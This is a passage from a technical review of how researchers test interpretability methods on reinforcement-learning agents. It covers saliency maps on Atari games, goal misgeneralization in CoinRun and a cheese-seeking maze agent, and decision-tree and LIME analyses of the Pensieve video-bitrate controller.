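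In Breakout, the researchers moved the bricks sideways. The highlight on the tunnel faded when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Because the paddle had been on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the pattern still did not carry over. The original highlight evidently depended heavily on where objects were on the screen, not on the tunnel alone. The paper does not separate the Breakout results by map type, and its example frames are perturbation maps.

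This test measured the saliency map, not whether the agent aims at tunnels. An agent that aims at tunnels on only one side would also fail it, so the result is stronger evidence against a general skill of finding tunnels than against any aiming at tunnels.

Amidar is a maze game similar to Pac-Man, where the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, and one possible explanation was that the agent used the score to track its position in a memorized route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways. They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with a random number at similar intervals, fixed it for the whole game, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. They recorded the first 1,000 steps of play and averaged the results over 50 samples.

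Reward changed under all four versions, typically because the agent died early, while the highlight on the score changed over time in nearly the same way as in normal play. The map correctly showed that the score mattered, but it could not distinguish a change that ruined the agent's play from one that did less harm. Similarly, a ranking in the earlier throughput example could not distinguish two rules that used the same readings.

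Enemies close to the player seemed more salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify and avoid them. In their last test, Atrey and colleagues first compared distance and saliency in 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved salient enemies nearer to or farther from the player. If the idea was right, saliency should rise as distance falls, giving a clearly negative correlation. The table shows the range of correlations for each map type.

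| Map type | Score: change in saliency against change in reward | Enemies in ordinary play: saliency against distance | Enemies moved by the researchers: saliency against distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.041 to 0.274 | −0.275 to 0.119 | −0.063 to 0.039 |
| Perturbation | −0.10 to −0.02 | −0.320 to −0.191 | −0.126 to 0.132 |
| Jacobian | 0.261 to 0.286 | −0.145 to −0.055 | 0 for every enemy |

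The Jacobian range for the score covers three of the four changes. The object range for ordinary play excludes the value of −0.298 printed for one enemy. That value is almost certainly a misprint for −0.0298, which, unlike −0.298, fits the p-value beside it.

The correlations are weak, but the paper somewhat understates them. Its text calls the object-map correlations for the score insignificant in all but one case, but its appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Perturbation maps also highlighted all five enemies slightly more when they were nearer in ordinary play. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, only one enemy still showed a weak effect in the expected direction. The pattern in ordinary play may have come from something else that varies with distance, such as the player's place in the maze.

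### Why highlights and behaviour come apart

A saliency map can highlight an object that has no effect on the agent's choice. One reason is that Greydanus and colleagues measured changes in the network's raw action scores, before the network converts them into probabilities. Suppose the scores for "left" and "right" are 5 and 1, and blurring a patch changes them to 7 and 3. The formula for saliency, half the sum of the squared changes, gives the patch a value of 4. The probabilities stay the same, because they depend only on the difference between the two scores. Even when the probabilities change, the same action may remain the most likely.

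The highlight may also come from the critic's map, which shows what the network used to predict reward. The "tunneling mode" in Breakout was a pattern in this map. The critic could highlight a half-finished tunnel because it raises the expected score, whether or not the agent is aiming at it.

An object can also stay dark even though it matters. It may duplicate what another object shows, like the two equal throughput readings that both scored zero under perturbation. Memory can have the same effect, because the agents that Greydanus and colleagues tested carried information over from earlier frames, while the blur affected only the current frame. A Pong agent could therefore predict the ball's path from its earlier positions, and the ball would stay dark although the agent depended on it. In a preliminary test, Greydanus and colleagues found that memory had the most influence just before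 the ball reached the paddle, which fits this explanation at least as well as the idea that the agent no longer needed the ball.

Later work on Pong shows that an accurate saliency map can still mislead. The built-in opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) presents maps that highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would hope from an agent that aims past its opponent. The agent easily beat the opponent in the normal game but could not return the ball once the researchers made the opponent invisible. The maps were right to highlight the opponent's paddle, but the agent apparently used it to locate the ball rather than to aim, as a viewer might assume.

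### Randomizing the weights

A simpler test, done before interpreting a map, checks whether it depends on what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. After each step they redrew the map and measured how similar it was to the original. A map that hardly changes as the network loses everything it learned cannot help anyone find a fault in that network. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels and compared those maps with the maps from properly trained networks.

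Plain gradients passed the randomization test, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed both alone and combined with GradCAM. Both versions produced maps that resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Randomization scrambled the signs of its scores almost immediately, but the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, so someone judging by eye could easily have accepted the map.

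Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran the randomization check on agents for four Atari games, using 1,000 states from each. They compared five perturbation methods:

- Occlusion, which covers square patches with a single colour, passed.
- RISE, which covers many random areas at once, passed.
- SARFA, which isolates the effect on the chosen action from effects on the others, passed.
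- LIME passed on two of the three similarity measures. Its high similarity on the third probably comes from the fixed image segments it uses, whose edges stay in place whatever the weights are.
- The blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues depended too little on the output layer, the layer that most directly determines the action.

Huber and colleagues concluded that the method was not very sensitive to the output layer because its formula adds up changes over all the actions. When they scored only the chosen action, the method became far more sensitive. Blacking out parts of the image instead of blurring them made little difference.

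Passing the check is only a minimum requirement. Huber and colleagues also started from a fully masked screen and uncovered it in steps of 84 pixels, most salient first, to see how quickly the agent's original output returned. No method did well on every version of this test. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, when the mask was random noise, randomly generated maps did better than all five methods at recovering the agent's preference for its chosen action.

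Failing the check is not always decisive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task and the images. When the images were built to contain several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed too.

### The case for maps, and later tests

Atrey and colleagues recommend saliency maps as "an exploratory tool", a source of ideas that someone then tests by other means. Greydanus and colleagues had already shown that this can work. Their Ms. Pac-Man agents played badly, and the maps suggested that the agents were tracking the corridors and ignoring the ghosts. This led the researchers to examine the reward, and that check, not the maps, revealed that the agents received no penalty when a ghost caught them.

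Newer work gives saliency maps a stronger defence. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) tracked how much saliency each object received during training, adding up the object's pixels and averaging the total over a fixed set of frames. In Breakout, the bricks received about 60 per cent of the saliency in agents trained with the algorithms DQN and QR-DQN, which learn to predict the reward from each action, and about 20 per cent in agents trained with A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly.

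Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above had no measurable effect on any of the agents. QR-DQN had scored about as well as A2C and PPO in the normal game, so those scores would not have predicted this result. The difference in saliency also appeared with three other ways of computing the maps.

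In a version of Pong with a second ball that earned nothing, the maps showed that agents still gave the useless ball some weight. A separate test, in which an agent could reach only one of the two balls, confirmed that agents sometimes played the useless one. These results make a good case for using maps as a warning, provided that someone compares many agents and then changes the game to check what the maps show. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a list of objects in advance and may obscure relations such as distance and velocity. An agent relies on such a relation when it uses one paddle's height to find a ball.

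In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues are more sceptical. They argue that only changing the environment can expose this kind of shortcut. Their HackAtari software changes a game by overwriting values in its memory. The first version, described in *HackAtari* (2024), had 50 variations on 16 games, and the 2025 paper reports more than 224 variations on more than 33 games. Many variations make the game easier, so a drop in score is hard to attribute to added difficulty. In one variation of Freeway, for example, the cars the player must avoid all stand still.

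The study tested about 130 people on 15 games, with one variation of each. People improved on 13 of the games after 10 to 15 minutes of practice on the original, while the agents' scores fell sharply on most of them. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15. These drops show that the agents depended on something in the original game, but don't identify it. For instance, an agent may fail when its opponent is hidden only because it has never seen such a screen. A Pong variation in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving while the ball approaches the agent is a cleaner test, because each frame still looks familiar.

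### The cost of testing one claim

ToyBox made the Amidar experiments fairly simple to run because it reports where every object is and lets the researcher move it. An operator without such a simulator would have to find separate ways to locate objects and to move them in order to test, for example, the claim that the agent has learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them.

Using recordings is the least demanding option. To repeat the comparison over 1,000 frames, the operator needs a saliency map for each frame and the positions of the player and five enemies. Someone has to mark those 6,000 positions by hand or extract them with an object detector. Atrey and colleagues point out that a lack of correlation in recordings can be enough to reject a claim early, as it would have been for object maps. For perturbation maps, the same recordings would have shown five weak correlations in the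 expected direction, but the operator could not have discovered from them that the correlations mostly vanish when someone moves the enemies.

The operator can also edit the recorded frames by cutting out an enemy, filling the gap with background and pasting the enemy somewhere else, then run the agent on the result. If the agent receives several frames at once, the edits have to be consistent across all of them, or the enemy will appear to jump. This test can show whether the agent's next move changes, but not whether the agent gets away, because the recorded game won't change in response to the new move.

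To let play continue, the operator has to change the running game. HackAtari does this through the game's memory because the source code is proprietary and its developers could not edit it. They first had to find out which memory cells control which objects. For the stationary Pong opponent, they used the cell that stores the ball's horizontal speed to detect when the ball was heading for the agent, and during that time they kept writing the opponent's old position back into memory. The alternative is to rebuild the game. *Toybox* (2019) describes a suite of rebuilt games, written in Rust for speed because learning algorithms need millions of frames.

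Once the game can be edited, running the tests takes little effort by comparison. If each of the four score changes in Amidar takes 50 games of 1,000 steps, the test needs 200,000 steps, plus 50,000 of normal play for comparison. Agents with memory are harder to test because they carry traces of each change into later steps. Atrey and colleagues warn that their method would not work well with such agents if the game is changed repeatedly. The operator would have to restart the game for each change, which is possible in Amidar but often not on a system that people are using.

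## CoinRun: an agent that learned to run to the end of the level

In the Atari studies, researchers started with a saliency map and changed the game to check their reading of it. In work on the video game CoinRun, one group published a detailed attribution analysis of an agent and reported nothing wrong with its goal. A second group then moved one object in the game and found that such agents pursue the wrong goal.

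*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to measure how well agents handle levels they have never seen. A program generates the levels, so the supply is practically unlimited. The agent starts at the far left of each level and must get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. The only reward is for collecting the coin. A level ends when the agent collects the coin, dies by hitting an obstacle, or reaches 1,000 time steps.

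### Moving the coin

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place, then tested them on new levels with the coin at a random but reachable position. The agents generally ignored the coin. They sometimes ran into it by accident, but they often missed it and carried on to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as competently as before. *CoinRun videos*, a set of recordings from a similar experiment, includes an agent that dodges monsters to reach the end and then earns nothing as the episode times out.

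Koch and colleagues called this an objective robustness failure, but the usual name is now *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its skills under new conditions but acts as if it had a different goal from the one rewarded in training. By their definition, an agent has a goal if describing it that way helps predict its behaviour, even if nothing in the network corresponds to that goal. The designers rewarded exactly what they wanted, so the failure was not caused by a faulty reward.

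The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 per cent of the time. They counted failures in which the agent died or got stuck separately from those in which it reached the end without the coin. The second kind became rarer as the coin was placed randomly more often. Judging by their chart, random placement 2 per cent of the time cut it to about a third, although agents died or got stuck more often.

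Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, report a repeat of the basic experiment. Their agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 altered levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline that ignored the screen and cycled randomly through three rightward moves. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small advantage plausibly came from avoiding monsters and lava and getting stuck less often. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

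These figures also help explain why the problem is hard to detect from training scores. If 2 per cent of the training levels have a randomly placed coin, and an agent that always runs to the end picks up 55 per cent of those coins by accident, it loses the reward on only about 0.9 per cent of all levels. Yet this small loss was enough to change what most of the agents learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly found that agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level went on to collect coins anywhere.

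### What attribution found on ordinary levels

The earlier analysis, *Understanding RL Vision* by Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), examines a network that receives one 64 by 64 pixel image and has no memory. The network outputs probabilities for nine actions and a value estimate, which here amounts to the chance of completing the level, slightly discounted for the time still needed. Their method can explain any of these outputs, but they concentrated on the value estimate.

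The researchers used Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zero activation, to score the activations of the third of five convolutional layers rather than the pixels. They then used non-negative matrix factorization to group the layer's channels into a few "features". They worked out what each feature detected by looking at the image patches that activated it most, and gave it a label such as "coin" or "enemy moving left". The labels are therefore interpretations too, and some were imprecise. For example, the coin feature also responded to the indicator in the corner of the screen that shows the agent's speed.

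The display shows which objects raise or lower the value estimate at each moment. Coins usually raised it and enemies usually lowered it. The agent failed about one level in 200, and Hilton and colleagues could usually work out why. In one case, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air, and the agent, which had no memory, drifted into it. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. They also found moments when the network misidentified objects, such as when it classed a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin and the value estimate rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single time step.

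To check whether they had labeled the features correctly, the researchers edited the network's weights so that later layers no longer received a given feature. If the labels were right, an agent without the buzzsaw feature should die on buzzsaws but otherwise play normally. The researchers ran each version on 10,000 levels.

| Share of levels failed because of | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Several or other causes |
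|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving-enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

This is much better evidence than a highlighted picture, because the edits produced specific failures that the labels had predicted. However, the edited network evidently still had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible in the game itself, the original network failed on them in 32.20 per cent of levels, more often than the edited network did when they were visible.

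Hilton and colleagues did not report a similar edit for the coin feature, and such an edit might not have revealed much on ordinary levels. An agent that runs to the end picks up the coin whether or not it detects the coin, and an agent that seeks coins might still run right when it can't see one, since every coin in training lay in that direction.

### Attribution on the misdirected agent

The researchers who had moved the coin also tested Hilton's published network on altered levels, and it ignored the coin just as their own agents did. So the network did not seek coins, even though it had a clear coin feature and coins had positive scores. The analysis of ordinary levels could still be correct. On those levels, seeing the coin meant that the agent was nearly finished, so the coin may well have raised the value estimate.

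They then applied the same attribution tools to the altered levels. The coin generally no longer received a positive score. Several features responded to coins mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground, but no feature responded only to coins. In one episode they followed from start to finish, the value estimate rose far more when the right-hand wall came into view than in response to the coin.

These observations are suggestive, but two choices make them hard to interpret. The altered levels came from a slightly different version of CoinRun than the network had trained on, so more had changed than the coin's position. The researchers also used the same altered levels to select the features and to score them. The network could still have had a coin feature that scored too low to be selected.

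A later version of the paper by Koch and colleagues adds maps that score pixels using the gradient of the value estimate. The end wall received large scores on both training and altered levels, while the coin, enemies and buzzsaws occasionally did. The signs of the scores were hard to interpret, so the researchers looked only at magnitudes. They concluded that the wall appeared more important than the coin, but the coin might still matter somewhat.

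All of these results concern the value estimate, which the policy does not use to pick actions during play, although the two share most of the network. In principle, the value estimate could respond to the wall even if the policy had learned only to keep moving right. So the maps don't explain the agent's moves, even though they are consistent with its behaviour.

A more recent attribution study of CoinRun, *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), made two kinds of saliency map for five types of agent and measured how varied the highlighted areas were and how quickly they changed. Agents with an added reward for exploring developed stronger attention by these measures, while an agent trained with DQN had diffuse attention and performed worse. But a measure of concentration does not show which goal an agent has, because the agent may be concentrating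 on the end wall instead of the coin.

### Why the training levels cannot settle it

Armstrong and colleagues use two reward functions to describe the problem. R gives a reward of 1 when the agent first touches the coin, and R′ gives a reward of 1 when it first reaches the right-hand end. On every training level, both give the reward at the same time, so any policy receives the same reward under either function. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent behaves like a maximizer of R′ on all levels, but like a maximizer of R only on the training levels.

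*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if the training situations do not distinguish the intended goal from a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the other goal in new situations. The proof does not establish which goal the agent will learn. Koch and colleagues suspect that the CoinRun agent learned to run to the end because "move right" is such a simple rule for choosing actions.

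Attribution could still help in principle, because it examines the network and not just its behaviour. Two networks that behave alike on the training levels may use different inputs, and their attribution scores may differ accordingly. In a toy example from Hilton and colleagues, every level ends with both a coin and a long wall. If the value estimate ought to rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The table adds a third network that uses only the wall. It shows Shapley values for a moment when the end is in view, assuming that the end is also in view in half the background frames.

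| Points for coin, wall | Rise in the estimate when the end appears | Conditional scores for coin, wall | Marginal scores for coin, wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 3, −1 | 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| 0, 2 | 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |

The coin and the wall always appear together in training, so the conditional approach divides the credit equally between them for all three networks. The marginal approach distinguishes the networks, but only by running each one on screens that show a coin or a wall without the other. No training level contains such a screen, so the marginal scores in effect already rely on altered levels, and the training rewards did not constrain the networks' outputs on those screens.

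Even if a ranking correctly shows that the third network uses only the wall, it doesn't establish the agent's goal. The goal might be to reach the wall, or it might be to reach the coin, which the agent has learned to find at the wall. A high score for the coin is just as ambiguous, because the coin also marks the end of the level. The two goals lead to different behavior only when the coin and the wall are in different places, which never happens on the training levels.

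Ranking the inputs by their effect on the agent's action, instead of on its value estimate, would not solve this. On ordinary levels, the agent would take the same route to the right with either goal. It has to vary its moves mainly to get past obstacles, so obstacles would probably dominate the ranking in both cases.

### Levels that separate the goals

Moving the coin to a random place is a fairly weak test of whether the agent seeks it, because an agent running right will collect many coins by accident. A stronger test puts the coin where the agent must leave its usual route to reach it. A separate test would help distinguish an agent that seeks the end wall from one that simply moves right, since neither would turn back for a coin.

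| Altered level | Agent that seeks the coin | Agent that seeks the end wall | Agent that moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin to the left of the starting point | Goes left | Goes right | Goes right |
| Coin on a ledge away from the route | Climbs to the ledge | Passes the ledge | Passes the ledge |
| Mirrored level, with coin and end wall at the left | Goes left | Goes left | Goes right |

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) bases a formal test of intention on the same idea. Suppose the agent were certain to get the coin whatever it did. If it had been running right to get the coin, it would no longer have a reason to do so and should change its behaviour. The usual CoinRun agent keeps running right, so by this test it never intended to get the coin.

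An agent may also fail an altered level because it can't handle the new screen. In ordinary play, coins never appear in the left half of the image, so an agent that seeks coins may not recognize one there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) adds two checks for this. The agent must still play well on levels where the two goals coincide, and it must score well on the suspected wrong goal in the altered levels. One of the paper's test games is a maze where keys open chests and only opened chests earn a reward. The altered levels have at most three reachable chests, so an agent that carries more than three keys is probably collecting keys for their own sake.

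A single altered level can also mislead. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem in a maze, then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It consistently chose the star, which suggested that it preferred colour to shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) followed this up by testing agents with plain coloured lines. Screens make yellow from red and green light, so a yellow gem differs from a red line in its green channel as well as its shape. Agents' preferences between a green line and a red one correlated clearly with their choices between a yellow gem and a red line. An apparent preference for the gem's shape therefore came from the colour channel through which an agent happened to detect its goal.

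Someone also has to decide which goal is the right one. Armstrong and colleagues ran a proprietary algorithm on 50 altered levels, without giving it any reward, and it produced two reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A person could then choose between them by looking at two images. After that choice, the retrained agent collected the coin in 71.70 per cent of altered levels, compared with 65.42 per cent when it pursued the average of the two rewards. The researchers work for the company that owns the algorithm, but their results suggest that a person can make this judgement quickly once the altered levels have made the alternatives visible.

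### Looking for the goal inside the network

The most detailed study of a misdirected agent's actions is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), in which an agent was trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. The researchers then tested the agent on about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and that corner, and it reached the cheese in roughly 71 per cent of them. A simple statistical model based on three distances, such as the number of steps to the cheese, predicted the outcome with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". The agent seems to have had more than one goal, with the layout of the maze helping to determine which it pursued.

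Mini and colleagues then examined a layer about halfway through the network. They found by eye that 11 of its 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. To see whether these channels affected the agent's moves, they replaced the channels' values with values from another maze. The agent's most likely action at the point of choice changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations was often enough to send the agent to a different part of the maze.

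These interventions change the agent's actions, so they show more than the value maps for CoinRun do. The network represented the cheese's position and used it, but the agent still ran to the corner in many mazes. Finding a representation of the intended goal inside a controller therefore doesn't guarantee that the controller will pursue that goal.

Some researchers have tried to detect goals with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's activations. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reports that neither linear nor non-linear probes learned to recognize goal-directedness in its experiment. It argues that this difficulty is partly one of principle, because different networks can pursue the same goal through very different internal processes. The environment also partly defines a goal, so the activations may not contain the whole goal.

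Attribution through hidden features may be more useful once someone has identified the bad behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) use it in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* to look for the internal features behind language models' harmful or otherwise unwanted outputs. But the CoinRun agent's behaviour on ordinary levels gave no one a reason to investigate.

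Another approach is to train a policy that people can read in full. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) does this with a decision tree that is itself the controller, not a surrogate for a neural network. Its case study uses a small grid world where the goal is always in the top-right corner and the lava is always in the same place. The study presents the readable tree as a way to detect a misgeneralized goal, and tests the agent on levels where the goal is placed at random and the lava's position varies. A revised policy solved those levels and remained readable.

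Unlike a ranking, a decision tree shows what the controller will do with combinations of inputs that never occurred in training. If none of the tree's tests uses the goal's position, the agent cannot respond when the goal moves. Checking this is practical in a small grid world, but a CoinRun image contains 12,288 colour values, and a tree that tested them one at a time would be very hard to read.

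## Pensieve: a video controller that avoided two bitrates

The video controller Pensieve has only 25 inputs, far fewer than the CoinRun agent, and streaming engineers already work with most of them. This makes it a favourable case both for ranking inputs and for extracting a readable decision tree. *Cracking Open the Black Box* (Dethise, Canini and Kandula, 2019) ranked the inputs of a trained model that the Pensieve researchers had supplied. *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used a tool called Metis to convert a trained Pensieve model into a tree.

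Both groups noticed that Pensieve almost never chose two of its six bitrates, 1,200 and 2,850 kilobits per second (kbps), and Meng and colleagues cite the earlier study for this. Both studies support the observation with a count of how often the controller chose each bitrate, which requires neither a ranking nor a tree.

### Ranking the inputs

Dethise and colleagues ran the model on 142 recordings of network bandwidth, using a 48-chunk video each time, which gave 6,816 decisions. For each decision, they used LIME to give every input a weight for its influence on each of the six bitrates. They added the absolute weights across the bitrates and scaled the totals so that the 25 inputs summed to 1. The table gives the averages for the top seven inputs.

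| Input | Average share of the weight |
|---|---|
| Bitrate of the last chunk | 0.377 |
| Buffer level | 0.184 |
| Throughput, latest chunk | 0.154 |
| Throughput, one chunk earlier | 0.028 |
| Download time, one chunk earlier | 0.018 |
| Download time, latest chunk | 0.018 |
| Throughput, seven chunks earlier | 0.017 |

The top three inputs account for 71.5 per cent of the weight. To check that the others mattered little, the researchers replaced each low-ranked input with its average value and ran the controller again. When only the top three were left intact, QoE stayed very close to the full controller's. Dethise and colleagues suggest that a version of Pensieve with fewer inputs would be simpler and quicker to train, although they did not train one.

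Dethise and colleagues also plotted each input's weight against its value. The weights for the buffer fell into four bands, with breaks at 12, 16 and 20 seconds of stored video. The buffer had little influence between 16 and 20 seconds, and they took this range to be the controller's preferred level. However, the bands may come from LIME. They used its default settings, which sort each continuous input into four equally populated ranges before fitting the linear model, so the plot would probably have shown about four bands whatever the controller had learned.

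In the throughput plot, the latest reading had little weight between 1,000 and 1,600 kbps. This puzzled them because they expected throughput to affect the controller's decisions as much in that range as in any other. They guessed that Pensieve acts by default as if throughput is in this range, but could not confirm it.

### From a neural network to a tree

Metis trains its tree to imitate the neural network. It first records the states that the network encounters while streaming video and the bitrate the network chooses in each. There are too many possible states to sample them all, and many would never occur in practice. But the tree will sometimes choose a different bitrate from the network, which changes the buffer and can lead to states that the recordings don't include. When this happens, Metis returns control to the network, records what it does from there, and trains the tree again.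 It repeats this until the tree stays close to the network's path.

The next step allows for the fact that some decisions matter more than others. Downloading a huge chunk when the buffer is almost empty causes a long stall, while a slightly oversized chunk does little harm when the buffer is comfortable. An ordinary tree-building algorithm counts both mistakes equally. Metis therefore draws a new training set from the recorded pairs of state s and action a, with probability

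p(s, a) ∝ V(s) − min Q(s, a′), taking the minimum over all actions a′

V(s) is the expected total reward from state s if the controller follows its usual policy. Q(s, a′) is the expected total if it takes action a′ first and then returns to that policy. V(s) minus the lowest Q(s, a′) is the reward lost by making the worst possible choice once. Suppose V is 20 in a state with a nearly empty buffer, and the worst bitrate would reduce the total to 5. In a less risky state, V is 40 and the worst bitrate would reduce it to 37. The differences are 15 and 3, so Metis draws the first state five times as often. In tests, this step improved QoE on 73 per cent of the network recordings, and the median gain across all recordings was 1.5 per cent.

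In the last step, Metis prunes the Pensieve tree, which can have about 1,000 leaves, the end points that each specify a bitrate. It uses cost-complexity pruning, which weighs the tree's errors against its size and removes branches that add little accuracy. Cutting the tree to 200 leaves reduced QoE by less than 0.6 per cent.

The tree chose the same bitrate as the network in 84.3 per cent of decisions. It achieved nearly the same QoE, presumably because when the two differed, their choices usually worked about equally well. The similar QoE makes the tree a good replacement for the network, but as with any surrogate, its rules may not reflect how the network chooses bitrates.

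Meng and colleagues also compared Metis with LIME. They sorted the recorded states into between 1 and 50 clusters and fitted one LIME model to each cluster. Metis's tree predicted the network's choices more accurately than the LIME models did. This is a fair test of LIME as a substitute for the whole controller, but LIME is usually used to explain single decisions, which the comparison did not test.

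### The last bitrate comes first

The top two layers of the tree sort states into four branches by the bitrate of the last chunk. The tests just below them use the buffer, the throughput and the last download time. Meng and colleagues describe the tree's initial split by last bitrate as new knowledge, because the usual hand-written rules start from the buffer or predicted throughput.

Dethise and colleagues had already ranked the last bitrate first, with about twice the weight of the buffer. The reward also makes this ranking unsurprising. It subtracts points whenever the picture quality changes, so a controller needs the previous bitrate to estimate the value of the next one. Unlike a list of average weights, the tree can show how conditions combine. For example, the same buffer level might lead to one bitrate after a low-quality chunk and another after a high-quality chunk.

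Meng and colleagues then used the finding to redesign Pensieve's neural network. In the original design, the last bitrate passes through the hidden layers with the other inputs. They added a direct connection from the last bitrate to the output layer and trained both versions on the same data. The new version's average QoE on the test set was 5.1 per cent higher. It also needed 550,000 fewer training epochs to reach the same QoE, which saved 23 hours on their machines. Both designs can represent the same policies, but they argue that the direct connection makes a good one easier to find.

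This is a practical benefit of knowing which input matters most, and a ranking would have been enough to suggest it. But the experiment compared only two designs. Without a third that gave a different input, such as the buffer, a direct connection, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from choosing the top-ranked input.

### How the missing bitrates came to light

Dethise and colleagues averaged the controller's output probabilities over all its decisions. The average was 47 per cent for 750 kbps, 3 per cent for 4,300 kbps, and close to zero for 1,200 and 2,850 kbps. To check whether the recordings had few moments suited to those last two bitrates, the researchers compared the bitrates chosen with the bandwidth available at each decision. They found many moments when 1,200 or 2,850 kbps would have suited the connection. They then ran the controller on an artificial connection with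 a constant 1,200 kbps, and it switched between higher and lower bitrates instead of settling on 1,200 kbps.

Meng and colleagues found the same gaps in their own counts. They were suspicious because both missing bitrates were in the middle of the range. Poor connections could explain why a controller never chooses the highest bitrate, but not why it skips one in the middle. The team tested Pensieve on links with fixed bandwidths from 300 to 4,500 kbps, and replaced the usual test video of about three minutes with one of 1,000 seconds so that any pattern would have time to show.

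The clearest case was the 3,000 kbps link, which carries roughly 2,850 kbps of video, so the sensible policy is to choose 2,850 and stay there. Pensieve chose it in 0.4 per cent of decisions and otherwise switched between 1,850 and 4,300. Three hand-written controllers settled on 2,850. One bases its choices on the buffer, another on recent throughput, and the third, robustMPC, plans five chunks ahead using a cautious throughput estimate.

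The buffer shows how the oscillation sustains itself. A four-second chunk at 4,300 kbps takes about 6 seconds to download on this link, so the buffer loses 2 seconds. At 1,850 kbps it takes about 2.6 seconds, so the buffer gains 1.4 seconds. Meng and colleagues recorded the buffer rising during the low-quality stretches and falling during the high-quality ones.

Finally, they looked at the output probabilities on the same link. The probability of 2,850 kbps stayed surprisingly low throughout, so the controller was not choosing that bitrate and then failing to keep it. The probabilities of the three lowest bitrates never reached 1 in 10,000.

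The Metis tree oscillated in the same way. A faithful copy reproduces the controller's faults, and someone still has to recognize them as faults. The ranking was even less likely to reveal this fault, because it lists inputs and the problem was with two of the outputs. LIME's weights for 2,850 kbps would be close to zero, as they are for any action a controller never takes. Adding up the weights across the six bitrates, as Dethise and colleagues did, then hides the fact that two of them contributed almost nothing.

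The fault may help explain the puzzling throughput plot. Throughput had little weight between 1,000 and 1,600 kbps, a range that includes one of the missing bitrates. If Pensieve switches between 750 and 1,850 kbps there according to how full the buffer is, small changes in throughput would have little effect on its choice. Dethise and colleagues did not propose this explanation, and it would have been hard to reach from the weights alone.

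### How much the gap costs

Whether this behaviour is a serious fault depends on how often the controller switches. Under Pensieve's simplest QoE formula, holding 2,850 kbps earns 2.85 points per chunk. A mixture of 41 per cent of chunks at 4,300 and 59 per cent at 1,850 has the same average bitrate, so it earns the same points for picture quality, but each switch subtracts 2.45 points. A controller that switched once every 20 chunks would lose only about 0.12 points per chunk, while one that switched every other chunk would lose ten times as much.

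Dethise and colleagues measured the loss by comparing Pensieve's reward with that of an ideal controller that could choose a bitrate exactly equal to the bandwidth. They used artificial connections from 300 to 4,300 kbps in steps of 50, with 4,800 decisions on each. The loss was always below 0.15 points per decision, and it was no greater near the two avoided bitrates than elsewhere. They concluded that Pensieve could ignore those bitrates and lose little reward.

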